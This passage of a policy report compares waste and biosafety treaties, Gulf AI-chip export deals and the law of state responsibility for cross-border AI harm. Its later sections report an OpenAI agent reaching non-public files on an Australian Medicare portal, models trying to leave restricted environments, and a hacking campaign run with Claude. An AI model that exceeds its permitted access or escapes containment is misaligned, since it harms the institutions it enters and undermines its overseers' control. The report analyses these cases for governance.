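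The main reason was that consent protects a country only if its government can assess a notice and check the cargo. The Basel Convention secretariat recalled in a press release, *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to* (2019), that some governments had seen the amendment as an answer to poorer states' difficulty in controlling imports. An export ban moves much of the checking to countries with better-staffed customs services. It also works when a waste trader has bribed the official who gives consent.

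The ban took 24 years to enter into force, in December 2019, and it binds only the parties that accept it. By April 2026, 104 had done so, but Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea had not. The ban also stops importing states from choosing to accept the waste. A modern Thai recycling plant cannot import hazardous circuit boards from Germany, even if the Thai government would welcome the business. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that the amendment gives importing states no express rights or obligations.

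OECD membership is also only a rough measure of wealth. Mexico is on the list, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not. Singapore may therefore still send hazardous waste to a much poorer country that agrees to take it.

A state can ban imports of foreign waste without the Ban Amendment. Once it notifies the other parties of its ban, all of them, including Singapore, must prohibit exports to it. Thailand banned e-waste (discarded electrical and electronic equipment) in 2020 and widened the ban to 463 items in 2025, according to The Nation's *Customs Department steps up fight against e-waste smuggling* (2026). Malaysia began enforcing an absolute ban in April 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysia tightens fight against toxic trade with e-waste ban*. The Ban Amendment therefore probably matters most for states whose governments cannot adopt or defend an import ban themselves.

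### Waste that moves without consent

About 5.1 million tonnes of e-waste crossed borders in 2019, only 1.8 million tonnes of it under controls, according to E-Waste Monitor's *The Global Transboundary E-waste Flows Monitor 2022* (2022). The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2024), gave the same total for 2022 and said that the uncontrolled 3.3 million tonnes went from high-income to middle- and low-income countries. ITU may have reused the 2019 estimate. Uncontrolled shipments were not always illegal, because some e-waste did not need consent at the time.

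Since 1 January 2025, all e-waste has required notice and consent, according to the Basel Convention secretariat, though the Ban Amendment still covers only hazardous e-waste. An exporter can no longer avoid the procedure by declaring old electronics harmless, but may still be able to claim that they are going abroad for repair, because governments disagree about whether broken equipment awaiting repair is waste. *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, from the Recycled Materials Association, an American industry group, predicted that the rules would significantly restrict US exports because the United States is not a party.

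Smugglers declare e-waste as other goods. In March 2026 Thai inspectors at the port of Laem Chabang opened 12 containers declared as scrap metal from Haiti and found circuit boards mixed in, according to The Nation's *18 falsely declared e-waste containers seized at Laem Chabang* (2026). The maximum fine is about a fifth of the cargo's estimated value, although offenders can go to prison for up to ten years. Thailand does not restrict imports of scrap metal, and its customs chief says X-ray images alone cannot show whether a container holds prohibited goods. Officers therefore need to know which containers to open and inspect.

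Much of that information comes from the Basel Action Network, a campaign group. By December 2026 it had alerted Thai customs to 833 containers, according to ThaiPublica's *กรมศุลฯจับขยะพิษปีงบฯ 69 กว่า 20 ล้าน กก* (2026). More than half never reached Thailand. Customs found offenses in 108 and no hazardous waste in 190, and had yet to settle the remaining cases. The group's tips were therefore right in about a third of the settled cases, which is far better than random inspection would do. But a state's right to refuse shipments is fragile if it depends on tips from a foreign charity.

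Customs at Laem Chabang seized 434 containers of illegal waste in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and have sent back 337 of them. But Thailand cannot always rely on the convention to return waste, because the convention defines an exporting state as a party. The United States tops Thailand's list of source countries for smuggled waste, and Haiti is also on it. Neither is a party, so Article 9 does not require either to take waste back.

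Governments have been less willing to accept rules on paying for damage. A 1999 protocol would make exporters and others liable for harm from waste shipments and require them to carry insurance. It needs 20 ratifications to take effect, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* still lists it as not in force. The Dutch treaty database's page, Verdragenbank's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage*, lists 12 ratifications, all but one from Africa and the Middle East. France, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom signed in 2000 but have not ratified. The states whose companies would most often have to pay had the least reason to join, and states that develop AI would probably be just as reluctant to accept similar liability rules.

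### Consent to a new hosted model

No treaty requires a country's consent before a foreign company offers an AI model there. If one did, and an American company wanted to launch a new hosted model in Kenya, the US government would send the Kenyan authority a notice with the model's basic safety file. Kenya could agree, refuse, ask questions or set conditions, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. Until Kenya agreed, the company would have to block users there. It could do this fairly well using payment details and network addresses, though some people would get around the block.

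Kenya could already block a model on its own, as Italy did. Under the procedure, Kenya would get information before the launch instead of after an incident, and the company would have to wait for Kenya's answer.

The number of notices would be a problem, since a company that served 150 countries and released a new version every two months would need 900 consents a year. One consent could instead cover a family of models for a year, like the Convention's twelve-month notification for regular waste shipments. The company would need to send a new notice whenever capabilities rose substantially or it weakened a safeguard.

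Drafters would also have to decide whether a state's failure to reply counts as refusal or consent. If it counted as refusal, as it does for waste imports, a regulator with three employees could make a whole country wait months for a model. If it counted as consent, companies would learn that they could ignore small states. As a compromise based on Basel's transit rule, each state could announce in advance whether a model may launch after 60 days without a reply.

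Few refusals would probably last under a consent rule for AI, because a country may lose far more by turning away a useful model than by turning away toxic waste. Kenyan companies would complain if their competitors abroad had a model that Kenya had refused. Some governments would abuse the power, for example by refusing a model that answered questions about the opposition. The convention does not require an importing state to justify a refusal. An AI treaty could require written reasons, which would make such abuse more visible but wouldn't prevent it.

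For the same reason, poorer states would have little use for an AI version of the Ban Amendment. It would forbid American and Chinese companies to supply them with the most capable models, when most of them want more access. Many governments would still be unable to judge a safety file, the same kind of weakness that led to the amendment. A shared regional office could help by reviewing notices for several states while leaving the decisions to them.

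The Basel Convention's ban on trade with non-parties would be hard to copy in an AI treaty unless the main developer states joined. If the United States stayed out, every party would have to give up American models or negotiate an exception like those allowed under Article 11. Nearly all would choose the exception, and the United States could then set many of its terms country by country.

### Open weights and the Cartagena Protocol

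Consent does not work for an open-weight release, because the weights become available in every country at once. Suppose 150 states agreed to a release and ten refused. The developer could block downloads from those ten, but people there could soon get copies elsewhere. Respecting the refusals would require prohibiting the release everywhere, which would give each state a veto over worldwide access. Developer states would surely reject that, and many deployer states might too.

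The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty of 2000 on living modified organisms, deals with a somewhat similar problem, since seeds can multiply after they cross a border. Its "advance informed agreement" procedure applies to the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting. The importing state has 270 days after receiving notice to decide, based on a risk assessment, and its silence does not count as consent. Later shipments of the same organism for the same use generally do not need the procedure. Requiring consent only for the first shipment suits AI models better than Basel's consent to each shipment, because the danger depends much more on what the model can do than on how many times a company supplies it.

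The protocol has a lighter rule for crops that people will eat, feed to animals or process. A government that approves such a crop for domestic use must tell the other parties within 15 days through a shared database, and they can then apply their own import laws. A similar rule could cover open-weight models, but the notice would have to come before the release. If a developer state published the safety file 60 days ahead, other governments could warn their hospitals and banks, repair weaknesses that the model might exploit, and object with evidence, though the developer state would still decide whether to release the model.

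### Withdrawing access and sending patches

Taking back a hosted model is easier than taking back a container of waste, because the company only has to cut off access. But things people made with the model can remain, such as malicious software or a smaller model trained on its answers.

Article 8 requires the return of waste only if nobody can arrange a sound alternative within 90 days. Where users depend on the model, a similar rule would be more careful than sudden withdrawal. The developer could offer an earlier or corrected version and give users time to switch, unless the danger was immediate.

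A security patch is closer to such an alternative than to a return. The company can install it for everyone on a hosted service, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to download it. The health ministry in the earlier example would probably download it, but would then have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. A patch can fix a fault that harms honest users, but it does very little against deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted the dangerous behavior would keep the old file.

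Basel's division of responsibility by fault would be more useful for AI than a literal duty to take back. If a developer hid a failure mode, or its government sent a misleading notice, the developer state should arrange for the system to be corrected or withdrawn. If a local company removed a safeguard, or a ministry broke the conditions of consent, the deployer state should deal with the problem. For open weights, the developer state's duty could include warning other governments, having the weights removed from download sites it can reach, and helping to detect misuse.

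## Gulf data centers: security commitments in exchange for AI chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia already have some duties as host states for AI, while the treaties on aviation, arms and waste can only suggest what such duties might look like. Both countries want large AI data centers and need American permission to buy the chips. In return, the US government asks for commitments on who may enter the buildings and who may use the machines, and it expects investment in the United States. These arrangements are not treaties; the United States grants each permission under its own export law and can change or withdraw it alone.

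### From national caps to named companies

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Switzerland, were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. A company could exceed its country's limit if its data centers met American security standards. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to give large clusters to those who accepted safety and security measures.

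The tiers did not follow income or whether a country develops or deploys AI. Japan was in a higher tier than Switzerland, although Switzerland is richer and neither is a leading developer of frontier models. The United States has a military alliance with Japan but not with Switzerland.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, though the formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Gulf states gained less from this than most countries in the middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports, still required licenses for exports to countries it had flagged over missile technology, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia was not in any of the restricted groups, so most buyers there needed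 no license for the next 18 months.

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati state-backed AI company G42 is building for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Saudi Arabia launched its own state company, Humain, that month.

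On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this a regulatory precedent, but the amounts were small compared with the planned data centers. Humain expects to run about 6,000 chips of the same generation on 14 megawatts. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power planned for Stargate UAE.

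The UAE then got much more under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that has exempted some buyers there from license requirements for advanced chips since 10 July 2026. These buyers are the country's government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The rule does not cap the number of chips, but the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it, and the rule does not explain what that involves. American export control specialists had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

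Qatar reached its own deal in November 2026. The Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips through 2028, of which 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate. The table lists the amounts. The Humain figures come from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| Project or approval | Size | Position in late 2026 |
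|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW of a planned 5 GW | In development |
| G42 license, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | License-free access until April 2027 |
| Humain license, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Further exports still need US approval |
| Humain and Nvidia, May 2025 | 18,000 chips at first; up to 500 MW over five years | Expanded in October 2026 |
| Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 | About 27,000 chips, 84 MW | First 14 MW due to start by the end of the year; the other 70 MW awaits final agreements |
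| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips | Approved through 2028 |

### Published and unpublished terms

The US government has published very little about the security commitments. Its statement on the G42 and Humain licenses mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* cites people who declined to give specifics. The clearest official description came a year later, when the Commerce Department said that Qatar's deal, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", covers physical access, remote access and customer screening.

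| Commitment | What official documents confirm | What is missing or only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | The Gulf deals require it | Which customers a data center must refuse |
| Physical and cyber security | The deals restrict physical and remote access | The standard, such as whether it should stop a foreign intelligence service |
| Reporting | It is a condition of the G42 and Humain licenses | What the companies report, and how often |
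| Limits on Chinese equipment | No published term | G42 gave up Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE already has over $1 trillion invested there | A UAE pledge of $1.4 trillion, with no published link to chip numbers |

The UAE's ambassador welcomed the license for G42 and listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). These investments are clearly part of the relationship, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the UAE would get fewer chips if its investment fell short.

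The United States has been more open about chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and an outside laboratory to test every shipment. The applicant must also list remote users who are based in China, Russia or several other countries, or whose owners are. Some secrecy about the Gulf sites is reasonable, since describing the guards would help a thief, but the US government could publish its security standard without describing any particular building. Other states could then judge whether the hosts are secure enough, or ask for the same terms.

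The commitments also come mainly from companies. The November 2025 licenses bind G42 and Humain, while the UAE government contributes trade controls and cooperation with American officials. A treaty duty would bind the state, so it would still apply if G42 sold its data centers or a new operator entered the market.

No published term concerns the safety of AI models. The deals protect American chips from theft and from use by China, but they do not require the hosts to regulate frontier training or report dangerous model behavior. The July rule even gives the UAE's armed forces license-free access. A treaty against catastrophic risks could borrow the customer screening and the rules on access, but it would have to add nearly all the provisions on models.

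Another gap in these commitments is that a host can promise guards and fences but can hardly promise that no missile will get through. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data center zones in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Instead of seeking a guarantee against attack, a treaty could require operators in dangerous regions to be able to erase model weights quickly if they are about to lose control of a site.

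### Who checks, and what follows a breach

BIS monitors compliance and keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The published documents mention no independent inspector and set out no consequences if G42 or Humain breaks a condition. BIS could presumably withdraw a license or refuse the next one. G42's exemption expires unless the US government acts, so it could lapse without BIS proving a breach. If G42 applies to keep it, the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The decision is based on American national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record.

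EnterpriseAM suggests the April deadline may be a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, leverage in talks about trade and investment, or a first step toward an American stake in G42. If either of the last two is right, G42 could keep every security promise and still lose its chips. Importers under the Arms Trade Treaty complain that exporters have similar discretion, but that treaty at least requires exporters not to discriminate.

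The threat of a cutoff is serious because the Gulf has no good alternative supplier. Almost all of its chips come from Nvidia, and rival American chips need the same approval. But a cutoff would affect only future deliveries, and the UAE has leverage over the United States. It hosts US military bases and owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Microsoft is a shareholder in G42. The United States may therefore find it hardest to punish the countries with the largest data centers.

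### Chips that reach China

A Chinese company can get around US export controls by smuggling chips into China or by renting them in another country. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which suggests that smuggling has been very important. In November 2026 the US commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Johnson also mentions reports about Megaspeed, a company involved in deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China, but this remains an allegation.

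There is no comparable public evidence against G42 or Humain. Before 2025, the United States blocked large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The absence of known cases since then is mildly reassuring, but BIS does not publish its monitoring results.

Renting was often legal, and BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to close this route. Exporters now need a license to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher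 and colleagues' draft treaty, and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The threshold should therefore prevent frontier training on rented chips, but it would allow a run that the draft treaty bans.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires exporters to keep records of the data center's customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data center does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that later wants to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs permission from BIS, even if it bought the chips for another purpose.

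These requirements are effectively host duties, but American law imposes them and the host country has no vote on them. The Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Disclosure may be the easiest host duty for a treaty to copy, because a government needs little technical knowledge to collect the figures.

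American policy toward China makes these demands harder to defend. The US government approved sales of almost 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The US can approve some sales and still oppose smuggling, because approved sales go through a license review. But a Malaysian official could fairly ask why Malaysia should pay to keep chips from Chinese companies that can buy some of them directly. A safety treaty would be more consistent, because it would aim to keep large clusters under supervision whoever owns them.

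### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers technology in exchange for inspections. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and under Article III they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The same article forbids parties to export nuclear material and certain equipment to those states unless the agency's safeguards apply. Article IV recognizes every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks those with the means to help the others.

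*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on Article III of the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor companies and large clusters, whereas the organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify jurisdictions. Parties to the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could start importing them.

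Belfield describes four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks transfers and ownership. Reports from six companies, among them Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Each holder signs for the chips it receives, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One feature estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. Others limit how many chips a buyer can link together, or shut a chip down unless it receives regular approval.
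4. The parties withhold chips from states outside the agency's safeguards.

Only the few governments whose companies control chip production would have to agree. The exchange resembles the Gulf deals, but every importer would face the same conditions, an international agency would judge compliance, and importers would not have to invest in the exporting country.

One of three objections Belfield concedes is that withholding chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip-making and algorithms that need less computing power. He answers that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments found relatively little diversion. Epoch AI's later estimate for China makes the claim about diversion hard to accept.

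He also accepts that critics may call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it separates states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could resent having their access limited until they regulate frontier AI effectively. So far, however, both have obtained chips without any published requirement for such regulation. They would have little reason to accept stricter safeguards under a treaty while the United States offered easier terms in private, so the exporting states would first have to stop making separate deals.

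The third objection is that China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, but notes that his scheme would at least give China a way to regain access. That offer was better in 2024, before the United States approved large sales without any such agreement.

The threat to withhold chips, like the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed, would put far more pressure on host states than on the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but both depend on American protection.

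Belfield's argument about stockpiles also depends on continued competition. He expects the threat to work because chips become outdated within months or a few years, which is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier. But if training were capped at a fixed level, a state could exceed the cap with old chips for as long as they kept running.

### When a host becomes a developer

The comparison with nuclear material fails in one important way. A data center built to serve users can often train a model with the machines it already has, while ordinary reactor fuel must be further enriched or reprocessed, usually at another plant, before it can be used in a bomb.

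If a Blackwell chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, twice the figure assumed for an H100, G42 and Humain could each reach 10^26 FLOP in 33 days with 35,000 chips. That is the bottom of Stauffacher's range for binding rules. Qatar's state company, QAI, could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than four months with its 100,000 chips. Each company would need to connect its chips into one cluster and find the engineers and data, which is hard but much quicker than building another data center. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already have programs to build their own models.

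The training limit would therefore have to apply to every host from the start, and inspectors would need a way to tell training from inference. Belfield's limits on linking chips would help, because exporters could sell hosts chips that are difficult to combine for a large training run. But big models also need many linked chips to serve users, so a strict limit would make the data center less useful.

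If OpenAI, a US company, trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE, the United States and the UAE would both count as developer states. A treaty could divide oversight between them so that an illegal run could proceed only if both governments ignored it. The United States would license the run and inspect the company. The UAE would keep its own record of the chips and their use, and would cut the power if the run had no license.

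### A host with less money

*Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* (Miller, Giraud-Reeves et al., 2025) finds that most governments lack the energy systems, planning tools, industrial capacity or capital to expand data centers quickly. A poorer country that overcame these problems would still have no trillion-dollar investment pledge to offer and probably no shares in American AI companies, so it would have to accept whatever terms Washington offered.

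The November 2026 rule suggests what those terms might be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the chips go to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. An Indonesian firm therefore has to wait for permission to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Jakarta without a license. A poorer host would most likely get an American-owned data center, with some tax revenue and jobs but little say over who uses the machines.

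A large cloud company probably protects a building and screens customers better than a new state firm would, so relying on one may not be bad for security. The company would also pay for most of this work. The government would still need customs officers who can recognize the chips, a register of large clusters and someone able to question the company's reports. For a country with one or two sites, that might mean a small office, which other states could help fund.

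Such a host would gain more from a treaty than the UAE would, because it is less likely to negotiate good terms alone. The treaty could publish one security standard, forbid exporters from adding investment conditions, and set a deadline for decisions, like the 30 days for applicants in the UAE.

But a country with the right to buy chips may still be unable to afford them. Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, yet most poor countries have no nuclear power station, and a chip treaty without finance would probably have a similar result. A country that could not afford chips could sensibly rent computing power from a neighbor that had met the safeguards. The neighbor would then have the host's duties, and the poorer country would have only those of a deployer state.

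## Cross-border harm by AI supplied from abroad: which state answers

No AI treaty settles which government is responsible when AI from one country causes harm in another, so a government with a complaint has to rely on the general law of state responsibility. The security promises in the Gulf deals do not settle this either, because they are meant to keep AI away from dangerous users.

### When a company's act counts as its state's act

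The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished codifying the law of state responsibility in 2001. The text, available in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, is not a treaty. But according to Lexology, investment tribunals almost uniformly accept it as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signature.

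A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. According to the Commission's commentary in a United Nations collection, the state need not have intended harm unless the obligation itself requires intent. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
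| 4 | Any organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army | A spy agency uses a model to enter a foreign ministry's computers |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while it does so | A private company uses a model to decide visa applications |
| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Hackers for hire carry out an agency's orders |
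| 11 | Anyone, if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government takes over responsibility for a company's attack on foreign servers |

A company that trains and sells models normally meets none of these tests, even if its government licenses it or buys from it. Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* explains that Article 5 excludes commercial activity, and that state ownership or general control is not enough to make the state responsible. Saudi Arabia would therefore not automatically be responsible for what its state company Humain did with a model. According to a legal guide from Chambers, Article 8 requires the state to have in effect caused the conduct.

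Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers without constant supervision, are not directly attributable to a state. This seems right for a company's agent. But if a government agency ran the agent, a court would probably treat it as the agency's tool and apply Article 4. Article 7 makes a state responsible even when its organs exceed their authority, so the government would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by showing that the agent had ignored its instructions. No international court has decided such a case.

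Article 16 covers a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act. The helping state must know the circumstances, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helping state had committed it. The article does not cover a state's help to private criminals or a company's ordinary sale of a model to a foreign government.

A developer state can therefore seldom be responsible for what its companies do, but it can be responsible for failing to control them if it had a duty to control them. Due diligence is the main source of such a duty.

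### Due diligence at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) worked out this duty in disputes over mines, massacres and pollution. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the strait. In 1949, it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. Control of territory did not by itself prove knowledge, but the court allowed the United Kingdom to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be. The same approach to evidence would help a victim of AI misuse, because the logs are usually abroad.

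The Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007 concerned the killing of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces, whom Serbia had financed and supplied. The ICJ found that Serbia had not directed or controlled the killings, so the killings were not Serbia's own act. But Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers, should have known of the danger and did nothing. The duty was one of effort, so Bosnia could establish the breach without showing that Serbia would have succeeded, but it needed to show this to get compensation and could not. The ICJ also warned against applying its reasoning automatically to other duties of prevention.

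In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The judges held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules and enforce them against private operators with some vigilance. They found no proof that the mill had polluted the river, but they ruled that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform the river commission before authorizing the project. Argentina received a declaration of that breach and no money.

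The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases. A company's emissions are not its state's act, but the state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate them. How much a state must do depends partly on the available science and on its own capabilities. Due diligence already combines the two ways of dividing duties. A state owes it because of what happens under its control, and a rich state must do more than a poor one. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment rather than AI.

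Due diligence has two practical weaknesses for AI. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so a government that leaves dangerous development unregulated might not breach its duty until somebody is hurt. And neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so a victim usually could not take either to court without its consent.

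### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The deputy prime minister said the portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records (BOL News, *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*).

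Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to react, as the timeline in documents that the government released in November shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
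| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticized the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions the company did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, which will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

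The United States is probably not responsible for this incident. OpenAI was not acting for the US government, and no published account suggests that the government knew about the agent in June. The duty of due diligence also concerns serious harm, and Australia has reported little damage beyond the cost of investigating. Albanese's decision to take the complaint to Altman therefore made legal as well as political sense.

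The US government would have a weaker defense if something similar happened again. Developers disclosed in July that their models had tried to leave restricted environments and reach outside systems (Lee 2026, *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*). A government that has read those disclosures can hardly call the next breach unforeseeable. Yet federal safeguards were still largely voluntary in November 2026, and bills to require audits and incident reports had not passed, according to Tam's overview of American rules, *United States*.

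Since January 2026, California has required developers of large models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Cahill 2026, *AI Legal Watch*). The Medicare breach may not count as critical, since nobody was hurt, and the reports go to a Californian agency rather than to foreign victims. But if a similar deadline had applied to OpenAI's notice to Australia, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

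Australia may get further with its own law than with international law, since OpenAI has Australian customers to lose. Brazil and the EU used such leverage when Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, produced sexualized images. Brazil's chief prosecutor threatened legal action within five days, and xAI then blocked such images where they were illegal, according to Just Security, but this did not protect other countries.

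### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, though China has long denied sponsoring hackers. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and, during a ten-day investigation, closed the accounts, warned the affected organizations and informed the authorities. A committee of the US House of Representatives later asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

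If Anthropic is right about the group, the campaign is attributable to China under Article 4 when the hackers were officials, or under Article 8 when they were following China's orders. But "state-sponsored" could also mean looser support, such as money and supplies, which the Bosnian Genocide judgment found insufficient under Article 8. Anthropic's technical evidence may identify the group without showing who gave it instructions.

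Even if a victim state could prove that China ordered the campaign, it would still have to name an obligation that China broke. International law has no general ban on espionage, and governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without damaging them violates that state's sovereignty. Australia would have difficulty connecting the Medicare breach to the United States, whereas a victim of this campaign might prove who was behind it and still have no clear violation of international law to cite.

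The United States has a good defense against any complaint that it failed in due diligence, because the American company that supplied the service detected the misuse and stopped it within weeks. But the company did so by choice, and no federal AI law would have forced a less careful company to do the same. The kind of customer screening that Gulf hosts have promised would have added little, because a data center's customer is the AI company, not the person using the model.

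### A model from state A, run in state B and used against state C

In the hypothetical case that is hardest to resolve, a company in state A publishes an open-weight model. A gang in state B downloads it, removes the safeguards and runs it on rented chips to attack hospital computers in state C. The attack lasts 20 days and costs the hospitals $10 million a day. On the fifth day, state C sends state B evidence of where the attacking computers are. State B could shut them down within three days but does nothing.

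State A has probably broken no rule. The gang's conduct is not attributable to state A, and Article 16 does not apply because the gang is not a state. State C could argue that state A should have stopped the release, particularly if tests had shown that the model was good at such attacks. But it would then have to show that the gang could not have done the same with another model.

State B resembles Albania in the Corfu Channel case once it receives the evidence. State B had to act on a credible warning, though it had no duty to watch everyone who rents computers. If a court expected it to act within three days, state B would be responsible for the $120 million in damage from the last 12 days of the attack. The other $80 million in damage occurred before state B could reasonably have stopped anything, so state C's hospitals would have to bear it or try to recover it from the gang or the company.

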